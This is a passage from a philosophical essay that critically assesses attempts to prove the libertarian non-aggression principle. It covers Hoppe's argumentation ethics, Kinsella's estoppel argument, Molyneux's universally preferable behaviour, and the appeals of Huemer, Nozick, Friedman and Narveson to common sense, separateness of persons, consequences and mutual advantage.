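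Ashbach (2021), in *Limited Self-Ownership*, points out that Hoppe claims to have shown that every alternative is impossible to defend. Hoppe can therefore use only what his opponents must concede, and they need not define the body as a single unit, though that definition is sensible. I can recognise that your body is separate from mine and still believe that you owe a kidney to someone who will die without it.

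The second limit concerns time. Murphy and Callahan imagined someone who thinks that people should normally control their own bodies, but that a government may conscript them if the country is invaded. He uses no force during the debate. Hoppe replied that a mathematical proof does not stop being valid when the mathematician finishes it, and Block said the same of Pythagoras's theorem. According to Ashbach, both misread the objection. The critics agree that whatever a debate establishes remains established, but they think it establishes, at most, that people own themselves while debating. That could always be true without giving anyone a right against conscription once the debate is over.

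The Belgian legal philosopher Frank van Dun, who had worked out a similar theory independently of Hoppe, gave a better reply in *Argumentation Ethics and the Philosophy of Freedom* (2009). He argued that if it is unjustified to assault someone during a debate, it is also unjustified afterwards, unless they have done something in the meantime to deserve it. He is right that the end of a conversation is no reason to hit anybody. But the defender of conscription gives a different reason, the invasion, and can do so without contradiction even if it is a bad reason.

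A further problem is that Van Dun's norms of argument include answering requests for reasons and accepting rational criticism, as well as refraining from threats and bribes. Libertarians do not believe anyone may force people to answer questions or listen to their critics, so they need another argument to show why the ban on violence is enforceable outside a debate when these other norms are not.

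Slenzok answers the objection about time differently. He says the argument never ends, because people make their claims to an unlimited community of possible arguers. But a community can go on arguing for centuries while most of its members are asleep or at work, so even if the argument never ends, it doesn't follow that every act of force interrupts it.

Murphy and Callahan also described a case in which libertarians would approve of silencing someone. A man shouts at the screen in a cinema whose rules forbid talking. Two employees drag him out, and when he demands that they debate whether this is just, they tell him to be quiet. The rule is still justifiable, because the owner could have defended it beforehand. People can therefore argue consistently for a rule whose enforcement stops others from arguing. Block objected that the employees do not contradict themselves, because they say nothing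 in defence of what they do, but the same is true of officers who silently round up conscripts.

The third limit concerns whom the argument protects. Aristotle could debate other Greeks, respect their bodies while he did so, and tell them that barbarians were slaves by nature. Kinsella answered that giving rights only to Greeks is arbitrary unless a real difference justifies it. Van Dun added that refusing to speak to people does not prove that they cannot reason, and that we should presume they can until there is evidence otherwise. These are good replies, but they refute Aristotle with facts about barbarians and a demand for equal treatment. His claim that barbarians were less rational than Greeks was false but not self-contradictory.

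Block instead accepted that the argument applies only to people who argue. He wrote that a mute who had never spoken, written or argued about anything could "commit all the mayhem he wants to" without contradicting himself. He thought this limit was reasonable because no theory can do everything. But a non-aggression principle that binds everyone must also bind the mute.

### Arguing with a slave

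Murphy and Callahan mainly objected that people can use something without rightfully owning it. Everyone who argues needs somewhere to stand, so a follower of Henry George, the American economist who thought that everyone had a claim to land, might conclude that nobody can consistently deny people a plot of their own. Libertarians would reply that debaters need only to use the ground, not own it. By the same reasoning, they need only to use their bodies. Someone who believes that God owns every human body and lends it to its occupant can therefore argue against self-ownership without contradiction.

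Kinsella objected that nobody can simply suppose that God owns us. Ashbach replied that a critic of this kind of proof can suppose it. Hoppe claims that every rival view is contradictory, so a critic only needs to describe one that is consistent, not show that it is true.

Eabrasu defended Hoppe by distinguishing bodies from land. People can sell a field and lose control of it, but they cannot hand over control of their own bodies. Even a slave decides whether to obey or rebel, so Eabrasu calls slaves "coerced self-owners". But if nobody can lose this kind of ownership, no slaveholder has ever taken it away, and a ban on taking it would forbid nothing. Eabrasu, like Rothbard in his story about Crusoe, treats the power to move one's body as if it were a right that others must respect.

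Slaves have argued, often very well. The economist David Friedman raised this point against Hoppe in 1988, and Murphy and Callahan added that Thomas Paine wrote part of *The Age of Reason* in prison. Hoppe answered that he had never denied that slavery existed, only that anyone could justify it. That is a fair reply, but the examples still show that people can argue when nobody respects their self-ownership, so self-ownership is not a condition of arguing in the way that being alive is.

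Slenzok therefore focuses on the master rather than the slave. A master who wants a real argument has to put down his whip. Slenzok argues that in doing so he accepts a duty not to use force, which implies that the slave has a right over his own body. If the master then refuses to free him, he contradicts himself. But people often choose not to use a power they believe they have, and the master may have put down the whip because he was curious to hear what the slave would say, while believing he could pick it up again whenever he liked.

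Criminals are an awkward case for Hoppe, because he and many other libertarians allow victims to make criminals work off their debts. Murphy and Callahan imagined a judge who invites a convict to appeal while telling him that he does not currently fully own himself. If the judge can say this without contradiction, then arguing with people does not presuppose that they own themselves. Kinsella replied that a convict is objectively different from other people because he has already attacked someone. That difference may well justify treating him differently, but the justification relies on a libertarian view of how crime affects a person's rights, and Hoppe was supposed to prove the libertarian view without assuming it.

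Block suggested that the convict argues with a body on loan from its rightful owner, and he denied that Hoppe had made self-ownership a condition of debate. On this reading, speakers presuppose only that somebody legitimately owns the bodies they use. Block accepted that, if God owned everyone, people would own their bodies only subject to God's will. Block's reply makes Hoppe's position consistent but gives up its conclusion, because a defender of dictatorship could say that the state owns its citizens and lends them their bodies for debate.

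### Ashbach's diagnosis

Ashbach traces these objections to two general mistakes. The first is the belief that anyone who argues has accepted some moral rule. A nihilist, who thinks there are no moral rules, may argue because she finds it useful. As the philosopher Danny Frederick put it, debaters behave as if each were free to control their own body, but that does not mean they believe it.

Ashbach then tries to strengthen Hoppe's argument by limiting it to conscientious people. Such a person would not argue if she thought she had no right to use her own body to speak, or that her listener had no right to use his to hear her. Ashbach argues that even this version fails for the listener. Suppose a millionaire has a private telephone line with three handsets, and an intruder picks one up to listen in. A security guard, who has no authority to let anyone else on the line, tells the intruder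 over the line to hang up. The guard relies on the intruder's unauthorised use of the telephone to get his message across, but he does not concede that the intruder has any right to it. In the same way, a speaker can rely on her listener's ears without conceding that he owns them.

The argument is stronger when applied to the speaker. A conscientious speaker must believe that she may use her body to say what she is saying. But nearly every moral theory allows that. Someone who thinks that people must always serve the common good can believe she is permitted, or even obliged, to argue for her view, while denying that she may do whatever she likes with her body.

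Hoppe's second mistake, in Ashbach's view, is to treat ownership as all or nothing, which is also what Zwolinski objected to in Rothbard's three options. Andrew Young, another critic, described a system in which each person holds a controlling share in their own body, but enough other people acting together can override that share. Van Dun (2015), in his *Reply to Andrew Young's "Argumentation Ethics and the Question of Self-Ownership"*, answered that Young had failed to understand argumentation ethics and had given no argument for his system. Ashbach thinks Young didn't need one, because a single consistent alternative is enough to refute the claim that there are none. This seems right, although it doesn't settle whether Young's system is any good.

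### A liberty or a claim

Dominiak (2023), in *Argumentation Ethics, Self-Ownership, and Hohfeldian Analysis of Rights*, makes the most careful attempt to repair the argument, using a distinction drawn by the early twentieth-century American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. I have a *claim* against you if you owe me a duty. I have a *liberty* to do something if I have no duty to refrain from it. Two people who see a coin in the street are each at liberty to pick it up, because neither has a duty to leave it for the other.

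Suppose Ann tells Ben that he does not own himself. Dominiak takes her to mean that Ben has no claim against her interfering with his body, so she is at liberty to interfere. If arguing with Ben presupposes only that he is at liberty to use his body, Ann has not contradicted herself, since he could have that liberty while she has hers, as with the coin. But if it presupposes that Ben has a claim against her, she has contradicted herself, because her words imply that she has no duty to leave him alone, while her act of arguing implies that she does.

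Dominiak defends the second reading. He holds that anyone who wants to settle a question by argument ought not to attack their opponent. He recognises that this "ought" might be merely practical. For example, he ought to have submitted his paper to the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* if he wanted it published there, but he had no duty to submit it. He argues that the "ought" in a debate is moral, because an attack would injure the other person and override their autonomy.

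Attacking Ben would be wrong for these reasons, but it would be just as wrong if he and Ann had never spoken. If Ann accepts the reasons, she already has grounds for a duty not to attack him, and Hoppe's argument adds little. If she rejects them, she can treat peace as a requirement for debate, just as submitting a paper is a requirement for publishing it. Most critics of self-ownership also claim much less than Dominiak's Ann does. A supporter of conscription, for example, can accept a strict duty not to hit her opponent and still think that the army may call him up.

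Dominiak also admits that his argument assumes people hold a right whenever a duty protects their interests. He rejects a rival theory on which they must also be able to release others from that duty. He acknowledges that self-ownership is a claim against everyone, whereas his argument gives Ben a claim only against Ann. He compares a right against everyone to a rope that its owner holds at one end and that frays at the other into threads, one for each person who owes the duty. He argues that nobody can consistently deny their own duty. But Ann might still deny that Carl owes Ben the same duty, and Carl would contradict himself by denying it only if he chose to argue about it.

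### Kinsella's estoppel argument

Stephan Kinsella, an American lawyer, developed a related argument about people who have already used force. In *The Genesis of Estoppel*, Kinsella (2016) recalls getting the idea from a contracts class in 1988. Estoppel is a legal rule that prevents people from taking a position in court that conflicts with their earlier conduct, especially if someone else relied on it. In one of his examples, a painter starts work on the wrong house. The owner notices but says nothing about the mistake, brings him a drink and asks when he will be finished. The owner cannot later refuse to pay by arguing that he never ordered the work.

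*Dialogical Estoppel, Erga Omnes Rights, and the Libertarian Theory of Punishment* (Dominiak, Wysocki and Wójtowicz, 2023) explains how Kinsella extends this rule to violence. Suppose Adam beats up Brian, who has done nothing to him, and Brian later proposes to give Adam an equal beating.

1. By attacking Brian, Adam showed that he considers it acceptable to use force on people against their will.
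2. If he objects to his punishment, he says that it is wrong to use force on him against his will.
3. His objection conflicts with his conduct, so he is estopped from making it.
4. Since he has no valid objection, Brian may punish him, up to the level of the original attack.
5. If Brian may use force in response, he must have had a right not to be attacked in the first place.

Dominiak and colleagues separate a narrow use of the argument, which justifies punishment, from a broad one, which is meant to establish rights in general. The narrow version assumes that Brian had a right and concerns what he may do now that Adam has violated it. The broad version includes the last step and, they note, needs extra assumptions, most of which Kinsella takes from Hoppe.

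Adam can escape the contradiction by admitting that he was wrong. People often do things they believe to be wrong, out of anger or greed, and he can say that beating people is always wrong, including when he did it. This condemns his own conduct, but it is consistent. The comparison with the house painter is also weaker than it looks, because the painter went on working after the owner led him to expect payment, whereas Brian did not rely on anything Adam led him to believe.

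Even if Adam has no right to complain, the punishment may still be wrong. A burglar whose own house is burgled can hardly express outrage at burglary, but the second burglary is still a crime. Someone who has never hit anyone could consistently object to Brian's revenge. The argument supports the common feeling that attackers have little standing to protest when their victims hit back. To show that hitting back is right, Kinsella needs a separate reason, such as the need to deter attacks or the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

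Another weakness of the broad version is that some people who use force are willing to have it used on them. A man who enjoys fighting may start a brawl and be glad when his victim hits back. He does not contradict himself, so the argument cannot show that he was wrong to start it. A tax collector who pays his own taxes is also consistent. To call him an aggressor, libertarians must first show that the money he collects belongs to the taxpayer. Estoppel therefore does not establish a general ban on aggression.

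Kinsella tried to answer people who doubt that there are any rights. He argued that a sceptic who challenges a right is really challenging its enforcement, and so assumes that using force requires a justification. Since that assumption is already a moral view, Kinsella concluded that the sceptic has no grounds for complaint when other people enforce their rights. Ashbach replied that the sceptic is only pointing out that nobody has given him a reason to believe in rights, which he can do without making any moral claim.

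Even if Adam is estopped from objecting to Brian, he might not be estopped from objecting to everyone else. Rothbard held that all rights of punishment derive from the victim's right of self-defence, and Kinsella usually writes as if only the victim, or someone acting for him, may punish. Suppose a stranger, Colin, tracks Adam down and beats him up before the police arrive, and Adam protests that he never attacked Colin. Dominiak and colleagues borrow a reply from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff: Brian had never attacked Adam either, yet Adam attacked him. They conclude that Adam has lost his right against everyone, to the extent that he violated Brian's, so anybody may punish him.

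Steinhoff's reply works well when Colin arrives during the attack and pulls Adam off, since few people would think that only Brian may stop it. It works less well for punishment afterwards. Brian might want to forgive Adam, or might prefer money to revenge, and Kinsella suggests that victims could trade their right to beat an attacker for some of the attacker's property. But if every stranger has a separate right to punish, Brian can give up only his own, and Colin would still have the right to beat Adam even after Adam had paid Brian in full.

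## Molyneux's test of universally preferable behaviour

Stefan Molyneux also hoped to prove the non-aggression principle by showing that rival principles are self-contradictory. He looked for the contradiction mainly in the rules people propose, rather than in the act of arguing, as Hoppe did. In *Universally Preferable Behaviour* (2007), which Mises Wiki reproduces, he compares his method to the scientific method. His method tests proposed moral rules for logical consistency and then against evidence, though the book relies mostly on the consistency test.

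### What "preferable" means

Molyneux uses "preferable" to mean required for a goal. Someone who wants to cure an infection should take antibiotics rather than perform a rain dance, whatever they believe about the dance. He accepts David Hume's point that facts alone never yield an "ought". For example, the direction a driver leaving San Francisco ought to take depends on whether she wants to reach New York, to the east, or the ocean, to the west.

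This definition is a problem when people have bad goals. Danny Shahar, a libertarian blogger, pointed out in *A Critique of Stefan Molyneux's Ethical Theory of Universally Preferable Behaviour* (2009) that refraining from violent crime is not necessary for any goal that everyone shares, since violent criminals exist and their crimes serve their goals. Someone who wants a rival dead, for example, may need to kill him. Shahar concluded that the definition yields only advice on how to get what one wants. To make sense of the rest of the book, he read "universally preferable" as "morally required", and Molyneux's arguments about particular crimes depend on that reading.

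### The argument from debate

Molyneux lists eight things that people accept by entering a debate, including that language has meaning, that truth is better than falsehood and that peaceful argument is the best way to settle disputes. If you correct my mistake, you mean that I should change my mind because my belief is false, not just that you would like me to. So anyone who argues that people should not believe in universal standards is relying on one. Molyneux compares this to shouting in someone's ear that sound does not exist.

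David Gordon, a philosopher at the Mises Institute, reviewed the book in *The Molyneux Problem* (Mises Daily, 2012). He agreed that people seeking the truth prefer it to falsehood while they seek it. But they can do this alone, without wanting to correct anybody, and he could not see what it had to do with duties that others may enforce. Molyneux's own classification strengthens this objection, because he treats logic, debating and the scientific method as universally preferable but says that nobody may use force against a person who ignores them. At most, then, the argument from debate establishes standards that, unlike the non-aggression principle, nobody may enforce.

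Molyneux offers four more arguments for universal standards. He says that nobody could be alive to argue without eating and breathing, that all sane people believe in some moral rules, that most people make similar choices, and that the human mind evolved by choosing well. Gordon replied to the first argument that a biological regularity is not a moral obligation. The other three also describe what people do or believe, so they have the same weakness.

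### Two men in a room

According to Molyneux, a moral rule must hold for all people at all times and in all places, as a law of physics holds for all matter. He thinks that saying some people may murder and others may not is like saying that some rocks fall up. He allows exceptions only for objective biological differences, such as a young child's immature brain.

Molyneux begins with seven possible views of initiating force: that it is always, sometimes or never wrong, that it is always, sometimes or never right, and that it has no moral content. He then removes the two "sometimes" views because, he argues, a universal rule must be all or nothing. He reduces the rest to three: everyone must initiate force, everyone must refrain from it, or it has no moral content. Removing the "sometimes" views excludes the presumption against aggression, which is probably what most people believe.

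To choose among the remaining views, Molyneux imagines two men, Bob and Doug, alone in a room. In the chapter on applications, also on Mises Wiki, he asks whether both could be good at the same time. If murder were good, they would have to kill each other at the same instant, because whoever died first would lose his grip on the other's throat and fail to kill him. A castaway alone on an island would be evil for as long as he lived there, because he would have nobody to kill. Molyneux argues similarly that only one of the men can be a rapist at any moment, and that the act is rape only if the other resists. If rape were good, resisting it would be evil, yet the supposedly good act would require that resistance.

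His argument about theft is easiest to follow as a series of steps:

1. Suppose that stealing is good. Molyneux holds that the opposite of a good act is evil, so not stealing is evil.
2. Bob has a lighter and Doug steals it. At that moment Doug is good, but Bob is stealing nothing, so Bob is evil.
3. Bob cannot become good by taking the lighter back, because it is still his and nobody can steal what he already owns.
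4. Doug cannot stay good either, unless he keeps returning the lighter and snatching it again.
5. The rule therefore gives opposite verdicts on two men in the same situation, so stealing cannot be good.
6. Nor can stealing be morally neutral. Molyneux says of murder that nobody may forcibly inflict a neutral act on another person, and the same would apply to theft.
7. Stealing must therefore be evil. Both men can obey a ban on it at once by leaving each other's things alone.

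The first five steps would count equally against charity. While Doug is giving, Bob is receiving, so they cannot both be good if giving is good and not giving is evil, yet nobody concludes that giving is evil. Only the sixth step separates theft from charity, by assuming that people may not impose their choices on others by force. That assumption is very close to the non-aggression principle, so the argument assumes most of what it was supposed to prove.

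Molyneux also uses what he calls the coma test. If giving to charity were an absolute duty, a man in a coma would be immoral, because he cannot give. It is absurd to blame him, so Molyneux rejects the duty. In *Essential Philosophy* (2023), he concludes that ethics can consist only of bans, since a sleeping man can obey a ban but cannot perform a good deed. In the 2007 book, however, he accepts that a man in a coma is not good for refraining from rape, because morality does not apply where there is no choice. He therefore exempts the man from moral rules, as he would an infant. Given that exemption, the man does no wrong by failing to give, so the coma test provides no reason to reject a duty to give.

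### Gordon's objections and Molyneux's answers

Gordon praised one idea in the book, that a moral theory should give the right answer in obvious cases such as murder. But he thought Molyneux had misread the rules he was refuting. A rule requiring an evil act might require it "at some time or other" rather than continuously, in which case two men in a room could both obey it.

Molyneux wrote a detailed response, which Gordon quoted and answered a week later in *Mr. Molyneux Responds*, published in Mises Daily. Molyneux argued that rape cannot be universally preferable because one man must want it and the other must not, so they cannot both value it. He later made the same argument about theft, because if I want you to take my property, you are not stealing it. Gordon replied that wanting something is different from thinking that someone is obliged to do it. For example, a defendant can believe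 that the judge has a duty to send him to prison and still not want to go.

Gordon was more interested in the argument that the victim would have to do evil by resisting. He answered that one person's duty to do something does not always give others a duty to let them do it. Suppose your child is sick and only I have the medicine. You have a duty to try to get it, but if I need to keep it for somebody else, I do nothing wrong by refusing you.

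Gordon thought the main disagreement was over universality. Molyneux said he had argued for his version of it, and Gordon replied that Molyneux had only repeated it. If a moral rule is objectively true, everyone who reasons correctly should accept it, but the rule may still mention particular people or circumstances. A rule that allows people to kill redheads draws an arbitrary line, whereas a duty of gratitude towards one's benefactors does not. Gordon thought the only way to tell which rules are arbitrary was to examine each one. This seems right, and it means that much of the moral argument remains after a rule has passed the test of universality.

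They also disagreed about property. Molyneux argued that a thief contradicts himself, because he denies the owner's property right while claiming one of his own. Gordon answered that a thief wants to keep the goods but need not think he has a right to them. Molyneux also argued that people own the effects of their actions, "be they good or bad", whether the effect is a book or a murder. Gordon asked what it could mean to own a murder. A murderer causes a death and is responsible for it, but neither fact is a property right.

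Molyneux also claimed that partial ownership is impossible. He argued that if people could own only half of what they hold, someone could take one of my two lawnmowers, but would then own only half of it and have to share it, and so on until everyone owned almost nothing. Gordon objected that this changes the rule. If I own half of what I acquire, that half is mine, and the rule does not allow anyone to halve it again. Molyneux replied that Gordon's quarrel was with mathematics, which did not answer the objection.

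Gordon withdrew his criticism of Molyneux for calling state schools "forced association". He had taken Molyneux to mean that pupils are forced to attend, but Molyneux meant that people are forced to pay for the schools. Gordon also admitted misstating Molyneux's distinction between moral rules and ethics. When Molyneux said that Gordon had accepted universally preferable behaviour by arguing, Gordon replied that he had never doubted that some norms bind everyone, only that Molyneux had found a way to establish them.

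### Four rules put to the test

The rule "everyone must steal" fails if it demands continuous theft, because Bob and Doug cannot both steal at every moment. If it demands only one theft in a lifetime, both can obey it, since Doug can take Bob's lighter on Monday and Bob can take Doug's pen on Tuesday. Molyneux objects that "if everyone should steal, then no one will steal", because nobody would bother to steal a wallet that someone else will immediately snatch. But if each person had to steal only once, most wallets would be safe on most days, so people could follow the rule, even though it would be a terrible one.

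The rule "stealing is permitted" may well be a contradiction if taken literally, since calling something stealing implies that the owner has a right to keep it. A clearer version is "anyone may take anything". Bob and Doug can both follow this rule whether or not they take anything, and so can a man in a coma. Molyneux excludes such rules in a footnote, where he says that moral rules must be absolute, so a rule that people "may" inflict their preferences on others does not qualify. But a permission can also be universal, as "everyone may whistle" is. As Shahar notes, most moral theories recognise acts that are neither required nor forbidden, including some violent ones.

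Molyneux says that self-defence is not evil, but also that it is not required, because if it were, others could use force against a victim for failing to fight back. Self-defence must then be a form of violence that is merely permitted. The blog post *9 brief criticisms of UPB* (2015) points out that, by his own categories, a violent act should be either required or prohibited. If some violence can be merely permitted, he needs a reason other than consistency to deny that taking things can be permitted too.

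Everyone can obey the rule "no one may steal" all the time, even while asleep. But everyone could also obey a ban on whistling, so a rule isn't binding just because everyone can obey it. Molyneux reaches the ban on theft by eliminating the alternatives, but he eliminates "anyone may take anything" only by refusing to count permissions as moral rules.

The rule "help someone in danger when you can" does not require people to be rescuing others at every moment, which would be impossible. If Bob and Doug are both safe, both comply without doing anything. If Doug starts to choke, Bob complies by helping him, and Doug breaks no rule because he cannot help anyone. The same is true of an unconscious man. Whether the rule passes Molyneux's test therefore depends on whether a rule may contain conditions such as "in danger" and "when you can".

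Molyneux denies that anyone has to dive into a river to save a stranger. But he holds that parents must feed their baby or find someone who will, and that letting the baby starve is murder. A parent in a coma cannot do either, so this duty also needs the condition "if able". He would answer that parents took on their duty by choosing to have a child. That might be a good reason to treat them differently from passers-by, but it is a claim about where duties come from and does not follow from the requirement that everyone be able to obey a rule at the same time.

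His main argument against conditions is that they make rules too specific. He rejects the rule "it is evil to eat fish" because the act is eating, and what a person eats is irrelevant, just as a theory of gravity cannot apply only to pink rocks. By this reasoning, a ban on theft is also too specific, since picking an apple from my neighbour's tree is the same act as picking one from my own, done to a different object. The non-aggression principle contains a condition too, since whether Bob may punch Doug depends on whether Doug attacked first. Shahar observes that an attacker's nature as a man does not change when he attacks, yet almost everyone thinks his victim may now hit him.

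Shahar gives the example of a rule that allows theft when the thief would otherwise die and the owner would hardly miss what was taken. Everyone could follow this rule. For such exceptions, Molyneux asks how hungry the thief must be and how much food he may take. These fair questions show that the exception is hard to apply, but a rule can be vague without contradicting itself.

### The comparison with Kant

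Molyneux's test resembles the one Immanuel Kant proposed in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that people should act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back". Kant argued that if everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would no longer work. Molyneux's remark that universal theft would put an end to theft has the same form.

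Kant's test and Molyneux's treat conditions and permissions differently. Kant's maxims normally include their circumstances, so he did not have to imagine people making false promises all day. People *may* act on a maxim that passes his test, but to show that an act is a duty, he had to show that they could not universalise a policy of not doing it. Molyneux accepts that some conduct, such as running for a bus, is neither required nor forbidden, but he holds that conduct one person forces on another must be one or the other. He therefore treats the failure of "everyone must steal" as proof that nobody may steal.

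Kant also reached a different conclusion about helping. He thought a world in which nobody helped anyone was possible, but that no rational person could will it, because everyone sometimes needs help. He therefore recognised a duty to help, though one that leaves people some choice about when and how much. He did not think people may force others to be kind, but he needed a separate theory of law and rights to explain which duties are enforceable.

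The German philosopher Hegel objected that Kant's test cannot show that theft is wrong without assuming that property ought to exist. A world without property may be unpleasant, but it is not contradictory. The same objection applies to Molyneux's story of Bob and Doug, because he begins it by stating that the lighter is Bob's.

### Which principles pass

Even if Molyneux is right that a moral rule must be one that everyone can obey at once, many rules meet this requirement. He himself says that everybody in the world could for ever obey a ban on living in a cave under the Washington Monument. Everybody could also obey a ban on all force, including self-defence. Molyneux rejects pacifism because he defines evil as something that people may use force to prevent, so if violence is evil, they may resist it violently. A pacifist would reject that definition. Molyneux adds that if it were wrong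 for people to prevent harm to themselves, vaccination and sunscreen would be immoral, but pacifists object only to force.

Other systems of property also pass Molyneux's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) contrasts private property, in which particular people control particular things and may exclude others who need them more, with common and collective property. A village could hold its land in common and forbid anyone to fence it. Every villager could obey that rule at all times, and under it fencing a field would be theft. Molyneux objects that communism allows officials to control property while denying this right to everyone else. That is a reasonable objection to Stalin's government, but it does not apply to a village in which every member has the same rights over the land.

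In 2007 Molyneux thought he needed no theory of how people come to own things, because anyone who speaks already controls his own body and "homesteads" the air he uses. Gordon answered that this leaves the ownership of external objects unexplained. By 2023 Molyneux was arguing that a settler who clears an acre of unowned wilderness owns the cleared land, because he is responsible for its existence. This theory of acquisition is much like Locke's and needs its own defence, since a rule that gave the settler the crops but not the land would be equally consistent.

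Molyneux's main target was government. In a later chapter, on Mises Wiki, he argues that moral rules are "independent of costume". A policeman who may not take his neighbour's money while off duty cannot gain the right to take it by putting on a uniform. The man himself has not changed, so Molyneux concludes that taxation is theft. But he also holds that a surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to an operation, although the patient's agreement does not physically change the surgeon. A change in circumstances can therefore change what a person may do.

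A defender of taxation could propose that anyone who holds public office under a fair law may collect the taxes it sets. This rule applies to everyone who might hold the office and is as consistent as the rule about surgeons. Molyneux replies separately that no citizen ever signed a social contract. This is a serious objection to taxation if people can be subject to a government only by their own consent, but his test does not establish that consent is required.

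## Arguments from ordinary moral judgement and from consequences

Rand, Rothbard, Hoppe and Molyneux hoped to prove the non-aggression principle, but other libertarians defend it without claiming a proof. Michael Huemer starts from moral judgements that nearly everyone shares, Robert Nozick from the fact that people lead separate lives, and David Friedman from the results of leaving people free. Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, starts from what self-interested people could agree to. Their premises are easier to accept, but most of those premises support only a rule with exceptions.

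### Huemer's appeal to common sense

In a passage from *The Problem of Political Authority* that Econlib reproduces, Huemer rejects egoism, absolute rights and the social contract as foundations for libertarianism. He relies on three premises instead:

1. Individuals should not attack, rob, defraud or otherwise coerce one another, except in a fairly narrow range of special circumstances.
2. Governments coerce people, because they back their laws with threats of force.
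3. A government may not do what it would be wrong for a private person or organisation to do.

Huemer concludes that most government activity is wrong. He calls his first premise a non-aggression principle, but he means only the ordinary prohibitions on theft, assault and so on, which the important needs of others can override. The economist Bryan Caplan illustrates this in Cato Unbound's *Plausible Libertarianism* (2013) with Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, who stole a loaf to save his sister's son. Most people accept that excuse, but they would not excuse him for stealing the bread because he would enjoy it more than its owner.

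Most people who disagree with Huemer will reject the third premise. They may say that a government has special authority because the majority supports it, or because it does a lot of good. Huemer replies by imagining a private group with the same feature. If most residents of a street voted to take a neighbour's car, the vote would not give them a right to it. He argues that no such feature would give a private group a right to make everyone obey whatever it commanded.

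Few governments need a right that broad. The philosopher Nicole Hassoun objects in *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (Cato Unbound, 2013) that a state may have a right to rule even if its citizens need not obey its bad laws. Zwolinski objects, in an argument Econlib discusses, that examples involving a few individuals cannot by themselves settle how to organise a whole society. No driver may fine another for using the wrong side of the road, but somebody has to set and enforce a rule.

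Common sense also includes the belief that governments may collect taxes. Huemer attributes this belief to bias, so he needs a reason to trust people's judgements about their neighbours more than their judgements about the state. His reason is that people of all political views share the judgements about neighbours. His example, in Econlib's *I Have Not Assumed Libertarianism*, is that a doctor may not kill a healthy patient for his organs.

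Huemer's argument therefore supports a strong presumption against aggression. Caplan explains in another Econlib post that the need to prevent very bad consequences can override this presumption, but that many laws do not prevent such consequences. The presumption would probably rule out a law requiring hair braiders to hold a licence, but it might allow a tax that pays for courts.

### Nozick and the separateness of persons

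In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick wanted a stricter rule, which treats rights as side constraints that may not be violated even to prevent worse violations by others. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would minimize the total number of violations, weighted by their seriousness. That view could require the authorities to punish an innocent man if this would stop a mob from killing and burning its way through a town, while side constraints would forbid the punishment.

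Nozick defends side constraints by contrasting a person with a society. People who go to the dentist accept some pain now to avoid more later, and those who suffer also benefit. Society is not a person who can make such a trade. When the authorities sacrifice one man for others, he is harmed and they benefit, and his is "the only life he has". Nozick infers that people may not sacrifice one another in this way. He thinks this prohibition best explains why morality contains side constraints, and that it also supports a libertarian ban on aggression.

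Nozick admitted that this reasoning does not cover force used for the victim's own good, so ruling out such force needs a separate argument. His side constraints are much stronger than presumptions, but in a footnote he left open whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

The separateness of persons explains why saving others does not compensate the man who dies. But the people he could have saved are separate persons too, and nothing compensates them for their deaths either. It is also unclear why separateness should protect property as strictly as life. A man dies if a surgeon takes his organs, but he can live much as before if he pays ten dollars in tax. One could therefore accept Nozick's starting point and forbid only the gravest kinds of aggression.

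### Friedman's appeal to results

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1995) prefers practical arguments because people disagree about justice but mostly agree that happiness is good. An argument that heroin laws violate addicts' rights will persuade only libertarians. Others may listen if he argues that the laws make drugs expensive, which leads addicts to steal, and that illegal drugs kill people because their quality is poor.

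He defends property in a similar way. Suppose that you have an apple worth $2 to you and $4 to me. If I need your consent, I can offer you $3 and we both gain. If the apple is worth only $1 to me, I cannot make an offer that you would accept, so you keep it. A ban on theft therefore tends to leave goods with the people who would pay most for them. (This is only a rough guide to happiness, since a rich person can outbid a poor one who needs the apple more.)

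The same reasoning produces exceptions. Friedman imagines a starving man, lost in the woods, who breaks into a locked cabin, phones for help and leaves enough money to pay for the damage several times over. He could not ask the absent owner, and both end up better off. Friedman concludes that the law should let people break in if they pay for the damage.

Consequences can sometimes justify a rule that has no exceptions. Christopher Freiman, in his chapter of *Arguments for Liberty* (Powell and Babcock, 2016), considers a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a delivery person for his organs. A law that allowed this would frighten people away from hospitals, and a secret policy would invite abuse, so Freiman thinks a utilitarian should support a strict ban. But a small tax to pay for vaccinations would not scare patients away, so to rule out such taxes, a utilitarian would need evidence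 that they do more harm than good.

### Narveson's appeal to mutual advantage

Narveson, in his own chapter of Powell and Babcock's collection, treats morality as an agreement that every rational person has reason to accept. He borrows from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. Suppose that A and B can each keep the peace or attack, and that they rank the results from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

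| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| **A attacks** | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by attacking. If B keeps the peace, A gets their first choice instead of their second, and if B attacks, A gets their third instead of their fourth. The same is true of B. So both attack and get their third choice, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Narveson thinks the purpose of morality is to escape it, and that people should keep the peace with anyone who will do the same.

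In a passage quoted in Mises Daily, Narveson calls "mutual nonharm" the obvious settlement because it usually requires people to do nothing. According to Reason's *A Pilgrim's Progress*, he holds that the agreement would contain almost no other basic duties. But people who fear being attacked may also fear drowning, and they would benefit from agreeing to throw each other a rope, so Narveson needs a further reason to leave out easy rescues.

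Self-interested people might also agree to much less than equal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that, without limits on bargaining, people will get whatever they can win by threats. A well-armed gang could demand yearly payments in return for peace, and its neighbours might be wise to pay. If Narveson forbids such threats from the start, he assumes part of the rule he wants to derive. Infants and severely disabled people are in an even worse position, since they cannot threaten anyone.

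Narveson's rule protects only those who are willing to keep the peace themselves. It would probably also have an exception for disasters, because people choosing rules for their own benefit would be unlikely to agree to let everyone die rather than allow a minor assault.

### A scratched finger and a tiny tax

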